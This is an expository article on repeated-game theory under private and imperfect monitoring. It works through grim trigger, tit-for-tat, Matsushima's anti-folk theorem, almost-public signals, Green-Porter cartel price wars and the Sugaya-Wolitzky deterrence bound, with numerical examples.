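# Sustaining conditional cooperation under private and imperfect monitoring

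## Repeated games and what players can see

A repeated game models a long-term relationship in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can base each choice on what happened earlier. Economists use such games to explain how parties cooperate without an enforceable contract. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation, in which a player cooperates only as long as the evidence about the partner's conduct is good enough, so the quality of that evidence matters a great deal. In the hardest case, called private monitoring, each player gets an unreliable signal of what the partner did and does not know what signal the partner got. Besides price-fixing, Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists trade in goods of uncertain quality and plain errors of observation as examples. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, adds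 jobs in which an employer has only a subjective impression of the worker's output.

The problem goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who assumed in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the few sellers in a market would like to agree on a high price, and asked what gets in their way. Any one of them earns more by secretly undercutting the others, so the agreement lasts only if the others can detect the cheating. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any single price cut, a seller who gives the cut to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, so secret discounts tend to go to a few large buyers. Rivals have to detect those discounts from their own sales. A price-cutter must be getting "business he would otherwise not obtain", and some other firm must be losing it. But customers also change suppliers for reasons unrelated to price, so a firm whose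 sales fall cannot tell a hidden discount from bad luck.

Stigler treated the detection of cheating as a statistical problem. If each established customer returns to the same seller with probability 0.9, the seller expects to lose a tenth of them even if no rival cheats. It suspects a rival only when its losses are one standard deviation above the average and that rival has also gained one standard deviation more than its usual share of the departing customers. With ten sellers and a hundred buyers, a cheat can take extra sales worth 5.4 per cent of its normal volume from each rival, or about 50 per cent from all nine together, before any of them has grounds for suspicion. If the nine pool their records, the total drops to about 29 per cent. Having more customers per seller also helps the honest firms, because random variation is smaller relative to sales.

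More rounds help for the same reason. In the dice game in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), someone who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 can put 20 losses down to chance, but 400 losses in 1,000 are much harder to explain that way. The rate of loss is the same, but 20 losses is about one and a half standard deviations above the expected number, while 400 is nearly seven.

Stigler's calculation covers how a firm decides whether to be suspicious, but not how an innocent rival interprets the firm's reaction. When a firm cuts its price after a bad month, its rival's sales fall. The rival doesn't know about the bad month, so it has to guess whether the cause is punishment, cheating or a dip in demand. Later theorists made this second problem central to the subject.

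### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two players who each choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). For Stigler's firms, C means keeping to the agreed price and D means undercutting it. One round of play is the stage game, and its payoffs to "you" are these:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| You play C | 1 | −l |
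| You play D | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so in a single round D gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

The running example uses payoffs from a laboratory experiment at New York University, reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015). In each round, mutual cooperation gave each subject an expected 42.2 points, and mutual defection gave each 19.8. When only one subject defected, the defector's expected payoff was 50.2 points and the cooperator's was 11.8. Subtracting 19.8 from every entry and dividing by 22.4 gives the table above with g = l = 5/14, or about 0.357. Because g and l are equal, cooperating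 lowers a player's own payoff by 0.357 whatever the partner does, and raises the partner's by 1.357, which is 3.8 times as much.

After each round the computer ended the game with probability 0.1, so games lasted ten rounds on average. In the theory this continuation probability of 0.9 is the discount factor δ, the weight of the next round relative to the present one. (δ can equally well stand for impatience, as it does for a firm that prefers profits now.) Theorists state payoffs as an average per round,

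(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs of the successive rounds. Permanent mutual cooperation is then worth 1, and any single round carries a weight of at most 1 − δ, which is 0.1 in the example.

A player's history is what that player has done and seen so far. A strategy is a plan that gives the probability of cooperating in the next round for every possible history. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another strategy. Theorists usually require more, since a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. In a sequential equilibrium, each player has beliefs about the partner that are consistent with the strategies, and each player's strategy is a best reply given those beliefs after every history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce.

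Defecting in every round is always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. The question is whether there are better ones. The simplest candidate is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both players use it and both see each other's actions exactly. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 per round. A player who defects gets 1 + g once and 0 ever after, an average of (1 − δ)(1 + g). Cooperating is at least as good if 1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g), which rearranges to

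δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The threat is also credible, because a player who kept cooperating after the partner switched to permanent defection would lose l each round. In the running example, δ is 0.9, well above g/(1 + g), which is 5/19 or about 0.26. A defector would average 0.136 instead of 1. The players are therefore patient enough to cooperate, and any difficulty in sustaining cooperation in this example has another cause.

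Grim trigger sustains full cooperation, but repeated games have many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players who see each other's actions and are patient enough can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold them to. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play produces them on average. In the prisoner's dilemma a player can always secure 0 by defecting, so every feasible pair of positive payoffs qualifies, including some rather unfair ones. For example, if one player always cooperates while the other defects every fourth round, they average about 0.66 and 1.09. Sufficiently patient players can sustain this by threatening to defect for ever if either departs from the pattern. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium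 people will find, or whether they will find a cooperative one at all.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Everything so far assumes perfect monitoring, where players see each other's actions exactly. Under imperfect monitoring, they instead see a signal of each action, good (c) or bad (d), that is wrong with probability ε. In the running example, ε = 0.1, so a player who cooperates produces a good signal with probability 0.9, and one who defects does so with probability 0.1.

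Under public monitoring, both players see the same noisy signals. In the public version of the experiment, each subject saw both the signal about their partner and the signal their partner received about them, so a player who generated a bad signal by accident at least knew it. Under private monitoring, each player sees only the signal about their partner. The running example is the private version.

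Monitoring is imperfect only if subjects cannot work out their partner's action from the points they earn. Aoyagi and colleagues therefore made a subject's points depend only on the subject's own action and the signal received. A cooperator earned 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, while a defector earned 54 and 16. With ε = 0.1, these points average out to the expected payoffs given above, and they contain no information beyond the signal. Stigler's firms are in a similar position, since the sales figures that determine their profits are also their evidence of what their rivals are doing.

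Private signals differ in how accurate they are and in how closely one player's signal tracks the other's. Monitoring is almost perfect if ε is close to zero. It is almost public if the players very probably see the same signal, even though that signal may be a poor guide to what anyone did. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, construct the simplest case by starting with a public signal and letting each player observe it privately, with a small chance that their observations differ. Two firms that follow the same market price through slightly different trade reports would fit this description, because a firm that reads of a price collapse can be nearly sure that the other has read of it too.

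Signals are conditionally independent if, given the actions taken, knowing one player's signal does not help predict the other's. In the running example, which has this property, if both players have just cooperated and one sees a bad signal, the chance that the partner has also seen one is 0.1, the same as if the first player had seen a good signal. Wolitzky places conditional independence at the opposite extreme from almost-public monitoring. Signals can be both almost perfect and conditionally independent, and Mailath and Morris point out that much of the literature on private monitoring studies this combination. Some punishment schemes designed for public signals still work when the signals are almost public, but with conditionally independent signals simple triggers fail even if errors are very rare.

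### What a shared signal provides

Noise on its own does not rule out cooperation. Take the public version of the example and let both players use grim trigger, defecting for ever as soon as either signal comes up bad. When both cooperate, both signals are good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so in every round there is a 19 per cent chance that two innocent players start punishing each other. If V is the average payoff while they are still cooperating, then

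V = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.81 × V,

which gives V = 0.369, the figure that Aoyagi and colleagues report. This is an equilibrium. Defecting lowers the chance of two good signals from 81 per cent to 9 per cent, and a player who tries it averages only about 0.17. But the players waste nearly two thirds of what they could have had.

They can do much better with a milder punishment. Suppose that after a round with at least one bad signal they hold a lottery whose result both can see, and switch to permanent defection only if they lose. A losing probability of about 6.1 per cent is just enough to make defecting unprofitable, and it raises V to about 0.906. The signals are as noisy as before, so the improvement comes from leniency, meaning that most bad signals go unpunished.

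Both schemes depend on the players always knowing which phase they are in. The two players see the same signals and lottery, so at the start of any round they agree on whether they are still cooperating or have begun to punish. From that point on they face a fresh copy of the original infinite game, with a common plan for playing it. Theorists call this a recursive structure, and it makes the analysis much simpler. They can check one round at a time instead of examining whole infinite strategies, treating the value of each possible next phase as a reward or a penalty for what the players do now.

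Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, made this into a general method based on "self-generation". A set of payoffs is self-generating if, for each payoff in it, the players can find actions for today and promised payoffs for tomorrow that produce it, such that nobody wants to deviate today and every promised payoff is also in the set. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, because the same argument applies on every later day. They also showed that the promises can have a "bang-bang" property, meaning that they need only come from the extremes of the set. The lottery scheme resembles this on a small scale, since it uses only two values, 0.906 for the cooperative phase and 0 for the punishment.

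Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin used these techniques in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for public monitoring. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) summarises the theorem as showing that strategies that depend only on public information can deliver every payoff that any sequential equilibrium could, provided that the signals are informative enough and the players patient enough. Roughly, signals are informative enough if they help players tell both that someone deviated and who it was. The players can then shift future payoffs from the suspect to the other player instead of punishing both, which would lower their total payoff. The public version of the running example meets this condition because it has a separate signal about each player.

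When signals are private, the players may no longer be in the same phase. Suppose that the players in the running example follow grim trigger mechanically, each reacting only to the signal they see. After a first round of mutual cooperation, the chance that at least one of them has seen a bad signal is again 19 per cent, but the chance that both have is only 1 per cent. So in 18 out of 19 cases where there is a bad signal, one player moves to the punishment phase while the other keeps cooperating, and neither knows which phase the other is in.

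Mailath and Morris describe the change in terms of states. A strategy of this kind works like a small machine, with a current state, an action for each state and a rule for moving between states when a signal arrives. With public signals the two machines always move together. With private signals each player has a private state, and to know whether the next action is a good one the player needs a belief about the partner's state as well. Under grim trigger that belief depends on what the partner has probably seen, which depends on the player's own past actions and on how often the signals have erred. (Public signals do not remove the problem entirely. As Wolitzky notes, the recursive structure holds only while players ignore their private memories, and players who randomise can come to know things about their own past actions that the partner does not.)

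The number of possible private histories grows quickly. In each round of the running example, a player takes one of two actions and sees one of two signals. This gives four possible records per round and more than a million private histories after ten rounds. A sequential equilibrium has to prescribe a best reply after each of these histories, even though the partner's own history could be any of more than a million.

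## Why simple trigger strategies fail when signals are private

Under private monitoring, grim trigger already fails after one of the shortest histories, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then gets a bad signal.

The same history causes no problem when signals are public. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium in the running example, although it yields a payoff of only 0.369. Both players have seen the bad signal, so each knows that the other will defect for ever, and neither has a reason to keep cooperating alone.

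Now suppose each player sees only the signal about the partner, and both intend to follow grim trigger. You cooperate in the first round and get a bad signal. Since grim trigger begins with cooperation, you know your partner cooperated and the signal is wrong. Your partner doesn't know you received it. With probability 0.9 they got a good signal about you, in which case they will cooperate again. Should you start punishing?

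Let W be your average payoff from defecting for ever against a partner who is still cooperating. You get 1 + g at once, and with probability 0.1 the partner gets a wrong signal and keeps cooperating, which puts you back where you started:

W = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ × 0.1 × W, so W = 0.1357/0.91 = 0.149.

The partner is still cooperating with probability 0.9, so punishing is worth 0.9 × 0.149 = 0.134.

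Suppose instead that you cooperate once more and defect from then on. Your payoff this round is 1 with probability 0.9 and −0.357 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.864. Weighted by 0.1, that contributes 0.086. Your partner is still cooperating at the start of the next round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so defecting from there adds 0.9 × 0.81 × 0.149 = 0.109. The total is 0.195. If you cooperated forever, whatever you saw, the total would be even higher, about 0.286.

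So you ignore the bad signal. But your partner can work out that you will ignore a bad signal after the first round, so nothing deters them from defecting in that round, and nothing deters you either.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, use the example of two fruit traders, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader sees what the other receives. If both are supposed to send good fruit, a lychee trader who receives bad mangoes has to conclude that they spoiled on the way. The lychee trader also knows that the lychees probably arrived in good condition, so the mango trader is probably satisfied and expects to continue. Stopping now would therefore end a relationship that is working.

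Grim trigger stops being an equilibrium when signals are private because neither player wants to do what it prescribes. The confusion that arises when only one player is punishing is not the cause. If both players could bind themselves to the strategy, private signals would give them about 0.40 each, slightly more than public ones. This is because the two still average 0.5 in rounds when only one of them is punishing, whereas a public bad signal sends both to 0 immediately.

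Waiting for more evidence doesn't fix the problem. Against a partner who follows grim trigger, your best reply is to ignore bad signals in the first two rounds and punish only after a third in a row. By then you have good reason to think that the partner has switched to punishment. But if both players adopt this more patient rule, neither defects before round four, so three bad signals in the first three rounds must all be errors. The partner is still cooperating with probability 0.999, so your best reply is again not to punish. The extra signals were informative under grim trigger only because the partner might already have been defecting.

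### A game with two periods

The general argument is easiest to follow in a two-period example from Wolitzky's lecture, where the second period represents the whole future of the relationship. In the first period, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives them 2 each, mutual defection gives them 0 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. In the second period, they play a coordination game with actions G and B. They get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 each if their choices differ.

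With perfect monitoring, the players can cooperate and then choose G if both cooperated and B otherwise. Each player gets 2 + 3 = 5. A defector gets 3 + 1 = 4, so nobody defects, and B is a credible punishment because it is the best reply to B.

Now suppose each player sees a private signal, drawn independently, that is good with probability 0.99 if both cooperated. A player who cooperated and sees a bad signal still believes, with probability 0.99, that the partner saw a good one and will choose G. Choosing G is then worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, and carrying out the punishment is worth 0.01, so the player chooses G regardless of the signal. But a partner who anticipates this gets 3 + 3 = 6 by defecting in the first period.

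Wolitzky proves that when signals are conditionally independent, both players defect in the first period of every strict equilibrium of this game, however small the noise. An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. Nobody randomises in a strict equilibrium, so each player knows what the partner did in the first period. Because the signals are independent, a player's own signal doesn't help to predict the partner's signal or, therefore, the partner's next action. The player has the same beliefs after a good signal as after a bad one and, by strictness, only one best action, so the second-period choice cannot depend on the signal. First-period conduct then has no effect on the future, so both players defect, which gives the higher immediate payoff.

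What happens at zero noise is strange. Grim trigger is a strict equilibrium when signals are never wrong, yet no strict equilibrium has any first-period cooperation when they are wrong one time in a million. Bayes' rule explains the jump. If a player thinks beforehand that the partner defects with probability x, the chance that a bad signal is correct is

x(1 − ε) / [x(1 − ε) + (1 − x)ε].

In an equilibrium where both players cooperate for certain, x is 0, so the formula gives 0 for every positive ε. Players therefore attribute a bad signal to error, however rare errors are, because defection has probability 0 in this equilibrium. The formula becomes 0/0 only when ε is also 0. Bayes' rule then doesn't determine what the players should believe, so they can treat a bad signal as proof of cheating.

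### Matsushima's theorem

Matsushima extended the result to infinitely repeated games in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). In Wolitzky's restatement, the theorem shows that under certain assumptions the only equilibrium is to repeat the stage-game equilibrium for ever, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. The stage game must have only one Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies (those that never randomise). The signals must be conditionally independent, and every signal must be possible after every combination of actions, so no signal proves what the partner did. The players must also use pure strategies that satisfy a condition called independence of irrelevant information. This requires a player to continue in the same way after any two histories that imply the same probabilities for everything the partner may have done and seen.

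The proof applies the two-period argument to each round in turn. Players learn nothing about each other's histories from first-round signals, so they ignore those signals, and first-round actions have no consequences. Everyone therefore defects in round one. The second round is then in the same position as the first, so everyone defects there too, and likewise in every later round.

A player who has the same beliefs after two histories has the same best replies after both, and can react differently only if indifferent between the two reactions. Independence of irrelevant information rules out such differences, as strictness did in the two-period game. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, gives a shorter version of the theorem, in which pure-strategy equilibria in general repeat a stage-game equilibrium. This version omits the independence condition, which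 strategies in much of the later literature violate.

Sekiguchi also explains why the jump at zero noise matters outside mathematics. People sometimes misread what others have done, and the others usually cannot tell. He concludes that any economic model contains at least a little private monitoring. If so, a proof that assumes perfect observation may describe a case that never quite occurs.

### Tit-for-tat under noise

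A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action or, under imperfect monitoring, the last signal of that action. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the partner appears to, so it might seem better suited to noise. Suppose two players follow it with the signals of the running example, whether or not it is in their interest.

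A single wrong signal is enough to make the player who receives it defect. The partner defects in response in the next round, while the first player returns to cooperating, and the two then alternate in defecting until another signal is wrong. If exactly one of the next two signals is wrong, the players are equally likely to move to mutual defection or mutual cooperation. Each of these states lasts into the next round with probability 0.81, so mutual defection is as persistent as mutual cooperation.

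If a player cooperates with probability x in one round, the partner does so with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) in the next. Starting from certain cooperation, this gives:

| Round | Both cooperate | Exactly one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

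In the long run, each of the four action pairs occurs a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is 0.5. With δ = 0.9, the average counted from the first round is about 0.68, because payoffs are higher in the early rounds. A lower error rate delays the decline, but any ε above 0 leads to the same long-run probabilities.

Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium here either. Against a partner who uses it, cooperating lowers your payoff by 0.357 now but raises the probability that they cooperate next time by 0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.357 = 0.977 today. Your best reply is therefore to always cooperate, which yields about 0.88 instead of 0.68. But if you always cooperate, your partner does better by always defecting.

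### When the signals are almost public

All of these failures occur only if a player who sees a bad signal believes that the partner saw a good one. In Wolitzky's two-period game, B is the better choice if the partner will choose it with probability above 3/4, so the punishment works if a player who sees a bad signal is at least that confident that the partner saw one too. In the running example, grim trigger's first punishment requires this probability to be at least 2/3, but with independent signals it is 0.1.

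Bhaskar and van Damme worked out how closely players' signals must agree for a pure strategy to sustain cooperation. In their model, bad weather can spoil both traders' fruit at once, so the errors have a correlation ρ. If the error rate is ε, a trader who gets bad fruit assigns probability ε + ρ(1 − ε) to the other having got bad fruit too. Cooperation survives small errors if ρ is above a threshold set by the payoffs, but sufficiently small errors destroy it if ρ is below that threshold. Just below the threshold, more noise can help, because frequent errors make it more likely that the partner has independently had one too. For example, with their signals and Wolitzky's payoffs, the threshold is 0.75. If ρ is 0.7 and the error rate is 1 per cent, a trader with bad fruit assigns probability 0.703 to the other having it too, which is too low for punishment. An error rate of 20 per cent raises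 that probability to 0.76, which is high enough for the equilibrium to work.

In a longer game, agreement about the latest signal may not be enough. Mailath and Morris (1999), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, found that grim trigger often stops being an equilibrium even when the private signals are arbitrarily close to a public one. Their example has a single signal about the pair, such as a market price. For illustration, suppose this signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.3 if neither does. Suppose also that when you read the signal as bad, there is about one chance in 1,000 that your partner read it as good.

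Under grim trigger, you start defecting after a bad signal, almost certain that your partner is doing the same. If you then see good signals, each one multiplies the odds that your partner is still cooperating by 5/3, because a good signal has probability 0.5 if they are and 0.3 if they aren't. After 14 in a row, it is more likely than not that your partner never noticed the bad signal. Eventually you are confident enough to want to cooperate again, but grim trigger doesn't allow it. If good signals were likelier when both of you defected than when only one did, the same run would make you more confident that your partner was also punishing, and you would have no reason to abandon grim trigger. That ordering seems less natural for a partnership. In their later paper, Mailath and Morris show that even with that ordering, grim trigger can fail if the private signals can take more values than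 the public one.

This failure is much milder than the one with independent signals, which arises after the first round in one game out of ten. Here it takes fourteen good signals in a row while both players are defecting. That is extremely unlikely, so a player who stuck to grim trigger anyway would lose almost nothing on average.

The solution is bounded recall, which means that a player's actions depend only on signals from a fixed number of recent rounds. In the public version of the running example, suppose both players cooperate if both of last round's signals were good and defect otherwise. This is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.389, slightly more than grim trigger gives. During a punishment, a player who cooperated alone would lose 0.036 immediately and gain only about 0.026 in expected future payoff, so both players strictly prefer to punish.

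If there is now a small chance that the players read the two signals differently, your partner's next action still depends only on what they saw last round, which is almost certainly what you saw. Older disagreements don't matter. Since your best reply was strict, a little doubt doesn't change it. The general theorem in Mailath and Morris also requires strict best replies and bounded recall. If an equilibrium meets both requirements and players condition only on public signals, it survives every sufficiently small move towards private monitoring. The theorem doesn't help when signals are independent, because you then can't infer anything about what your partner saw, even from your latest signal.

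It is less clear how much cooperation players lose when they are limited to bounded recall. Mailath and Morris cite work showing that, for some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, requiring bounded recall and symmetric play makes the set of equilibrium payoffs collapse. They also withdrew their earlier proof of a folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect, because its strategies turned out not to have bounded recall. But *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) proves that the folk theorem for perfect monitoring still holds when players may use only bounded-recall strategies.

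### Which assumptions can go

Correlated signals are therefore one way to avoid the conclusion of Matsushima's theorem, but many partners don't have them. The theorem's other assumptions can be dropped even when signals are independent.

If players randomise, a bad signal becomes informative. Suppose your partner defects in the first round with probability 0.1. A bad signal raises the probability that they defected to 0.5 when ε = 0.1, and to 0.92 when ε = 0.01. You may then want to punish. Bhaskar and van Damme sum this up as "cooperation requires defection", but the defection can lower payoffs substantially. In their solution, each player chooses at random between two plans. One is to cooperate and then respond to the signal, and the other is to defect and expect punishment. With Wolitzky's payoffs and almost no noise, each player chooses the cooperative plan with probability of only one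 half, and they average 2.5. They could get 3 by defecting in the first period and choosing G in the second. Much of the loss comes from punishments that are harsher than necessary. If both players can observe a random event, such as the weather, and agree to forgive on sunny days, they can get close to 5.

In the infinitely repeated game, Sekiguchi came close to full cooperation by mixing grim trigger with constant defection, but that construction directly covers only players who are not too patient. Compte (2002) explains why in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*. When players are patient enough, every equilibrium in which they never return to cooperation after starting to defect gives them payoffs close to what they could secure alone, which is 0 in the running example. Patience normally makes cooperation easier, so this is a serious weakness of permanent punishment.

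Players can also respond to signals they know to be uninformative, provided they are indifferent about how to respond. *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) used such responses to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals, the setting of the 1991 theorem, without requiring any particular level of signal accuracy. But it is unclear why indifferent players would choose exactly the responses that support cooperation. *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski, 2012) added small random shocks to the players' payoffs and considered strategies that distinguish only finitely many classes of past history. The players then played a stage-game equilibrium in every round for a broad class of monitoring structures.

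Finally, the theorem assumes that the players never talk. A trader who receives bad fruit could call to complain, which would turn a private signal into a public one. Bhaskar and van Damme point out that complaining fails if the traders meet only twice, because any punishment for the sender also hurts the person complaining, who believes the sender is innocent. But in infinitely repeated games, communication can restore the folk theorem.

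## How well noisy signals can tell bad luck from cheating

A bad signal is evidence of cheating only if the partner might have cheated. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people you could meet in the running example always defect and everyone else always cooperates. If you meet someone from this group and get a bad signal, how likely is it that they defected?

The answer depends on the likelihood ratio L, how many times more likely a bad signal is from a defector than from a cooperator. With ε = 0.1, L is 0.9/0.1 = 9. You started with odds of 1 to 19 that your partner was a defector. A bad signal multiplies those odds by 9, giving 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32 per cent, so your partner is still probably innocent. A second bad signal in a row raises the probability to 81 per cent, and a third to 97 per cent. A good signal divides the odds by 9, so one bad signal and one good one return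 them to 1 to 19. With ε = 0.4, L is only 1.5, and you would need 11 bad signals in a row to be as confident as you would be after two with ε = 0.1.

Constant defectors are easy to catch. A partner who cheats at random in one round out of ten is much harder to spot, because they produce bad signals with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an honest partner. Suppose you count bad signals over n rounds, accuse your partner if the count passes some threshold, and want to be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time about either type. The honest count has mean 0.10n and standard deviation √(0.09n). The cheat's count has mean 0.18n and standard deviation √(0.1476n). The threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the honest mean and 1.645 below the cheat's:

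0.10n + 1.645√(0.09n) = 0.18n − 1.645√(0.1476n)

√n = 1.645 × (0.300 + 0.384)/0.08 ≈ 14.1, so n ≈ 198.

Over 200 rounds, an honest partner produces 20 bad signals on average and the cheat produces 36, so you would accuse anyone with more than about 27. But games with δ = 0.9 last ten rounds on average, and fewer than one in a billion reaches 200. If you accused anyone with three or more bad signals after ten rounds, you would catch 26 per cent of these cheats and wrongly accuse 7 per cent of honest partners. Identifying a partner who cheated half as often would take about 700 rounds, because halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of rounds you need.

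### Why players punish the innocent

With enough rounds, players could use statistics to tell bad luck from cheating in all of these cases. But more data doesn't help in an equilibrium where everyone cooperates, because the players already know that every bad signal is an error. They still have to punish some bad signals, even though no one has cheated, because they would all cheat if bad signals were never punished.

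Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for a cartel. Several firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The market price depends on total output and on a random demand shock. All firms see the price, but they don't see the shock or each other's output. They agree to restrict production until the price falls below a "trigger price", then to produce their Cournot outputs (the equilibrium of the one-round game) for T − 1 periods, and then to restrict production again. If a firm earns m per period while the cartel is restricting output and c during a price war, and the price falls below the trigger with probability F in a normal period, its average payoff is

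c + (m − c)(1 − δ)/[1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F].

A firm that secretly overproduces raises its own profit now, but it also raises F. In equilibrium, these two effects exactly balance for a small increase in output. Achieving this balance usually requires firms to give up some profit in normal periods too. Green and Porter note that a cartel that chooses its trigger and the length of its price wars optimally doesn't produce the monopoly output, because departing from that output allows rarer or shorter wars.

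No firm in this model ever cheats. Each can work out what the others will produce, so it knows that a low price reflects weak demand rather than cheating. The firms still start a price war because joining is each firm's best reply once the others have switched to Cournot output, and because no firm would have an interest in restricting output the rest of the time if low prices were ignored. The price war lowers profits, but the prospect of it deters cheating. If firms could meet after each low price and agree to overlook it, they would all be better off that day, but they could not sustain the cartel.

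The public version of the running example shows how large this loss is. Both players defect for one round whenever at least one of the two signals is bad, and then return to cooperation. Here m = 1, c = 0, F = 0.19 and T = 2, so the payoff is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09 × 0.19) = 0.854. Cheating brings an immediate gain of 0.036 and an expected future loss of 0.055, so nobody cheats, but the players still spend about one round in six punishing each other. In a hypothetical industry that Green and Porter describe, with weekly prices, a trigger probability of 2.5 per cent and T = 11, firms have a ten-week price war about once a year.

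Players can lower the cost by choosing more carefully which signals to punish. Let q be the probability of the triggering event when both cooperate and Lq the probability when one cheats. If punishment costs each player x, measured in one-round payoffs, deterrence requires (Lq − q)x to be at least g. Honest players pay qx per round on average, so their payoff is at most

1 − g/(L − 1).

The event "at least one bad signal" has probability 0.19 if both cooperate and 0.91 if one cheats, so L is 4.8 and the formula gives 0.906, the payoff of the lottery in the first section. "Both signals bad" has probabilities 0.01 and 0.09, so L is 9. If the players switch to permanent defection after 52 per cent of such events and never punish anything else, they get 0.955. *green porter model and aps1986* (yyasuda, 2010) reproduces a passage in which David Pearce makes the same point about cartels. Punishing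 a wider range of outcomes more mildly generally wastes more, he argues, because the wider range distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour.

The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula. Players need some patience for a large enough x to exist, but more patience than that doesn't reduce the loss. When ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, x is too small. Permanent defection after every pair of bad signals gives the players 0.41 each, and a cheat still gains 0.036 now against an expected loss of 0.029. Punishing after a single bad signal as well makes matters worse, so no scheme that punishes both players together can sustain cooperation here.

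### A limit on deterrence

Joint punishment is only one way to use signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that applies to every Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals. They imagined giving all the signals to a neutral mediator who privately tells each player what to do. Society then has the same information as before, distributed in the most useful way, so whatever is impossible with the mediator is impossible without one. Their bound is

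gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

The gain is what a player would add to a round's payoff by deviating, and the variance is that of the player's one-round payoffs. Both are averages over the whole game, with early rounds counting for more. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the signals. If p(y) is the probability of signal y when the player complies and p′(y) the probability when the player deviates, detectability is the chi-squared divergence

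χ² = Σ p(y) × [(p(y) − p′(y))/p(y)]².

For a cooperator who defects when ε = 0.1, χ² is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)² + 0.1 × (0.8/0.1)² = 0.71 + 6.40 = 7.11. Most of this comes from the bad signal, which is good evidence of defection because cooperators rarely produce it. In general, χ² = (1 − 2ε)²/[ε(1 − ε)], so when ε = 0.4 it falls to 0.04/0.24 = 0.17. Raising the error rate from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore makes cheating about 43 times less detectable by this measure.

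The proof begins with a single round. Let w(y) be the payoff that a player can expect from the next round on after signal y. Deviating makes some signals likelier and others less likely, which lowers the expected value of w by

Σ (p(y) − p′(y))w(y) = Σ p(y) × [(p(y) − p′(y))/p(y)] × (w(y) − average w).

Subtracting the average is harmless because the differences p(y) − p′(y) sum to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits this loss to √(χ² × Var(w)). To deter the deviation, δ times the loss must be at least (1 − δ) times the gain, so

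Var(w) ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ]² × gain²/χ².

Each round's signal has to add a certain amount of variance, F*, to the player's prospects. This variance can't accumulate forever, because payoffs are bounded, and it can only come from rounds that actually turn out better or worse.

The argument is simplest if the total variance of a player's prospects, S, is the same in every round. Looking ahead to the next round, S consists of what the player's history so far already accounts for, S − F*, and the new part, F*. The value of the game today is a weighted average of today's payoff, with weight 1 − δ, and expected future payoffs, with weight δ. The variance of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the variances, so

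S ≤ (1 − δ)Var(u) + δ(S − F*),

where u is the one-round payoff. Since S can't be negative, F* is at most [(1 − δ)/δ] × Var(u). Combining this with the minimum that deterrence requires gives the bound. Sugaya and Wolitzky's full proof doesn't assume a constant S. They link the inequalities from one round to the next, starting from zero variance, and then average over rounds.

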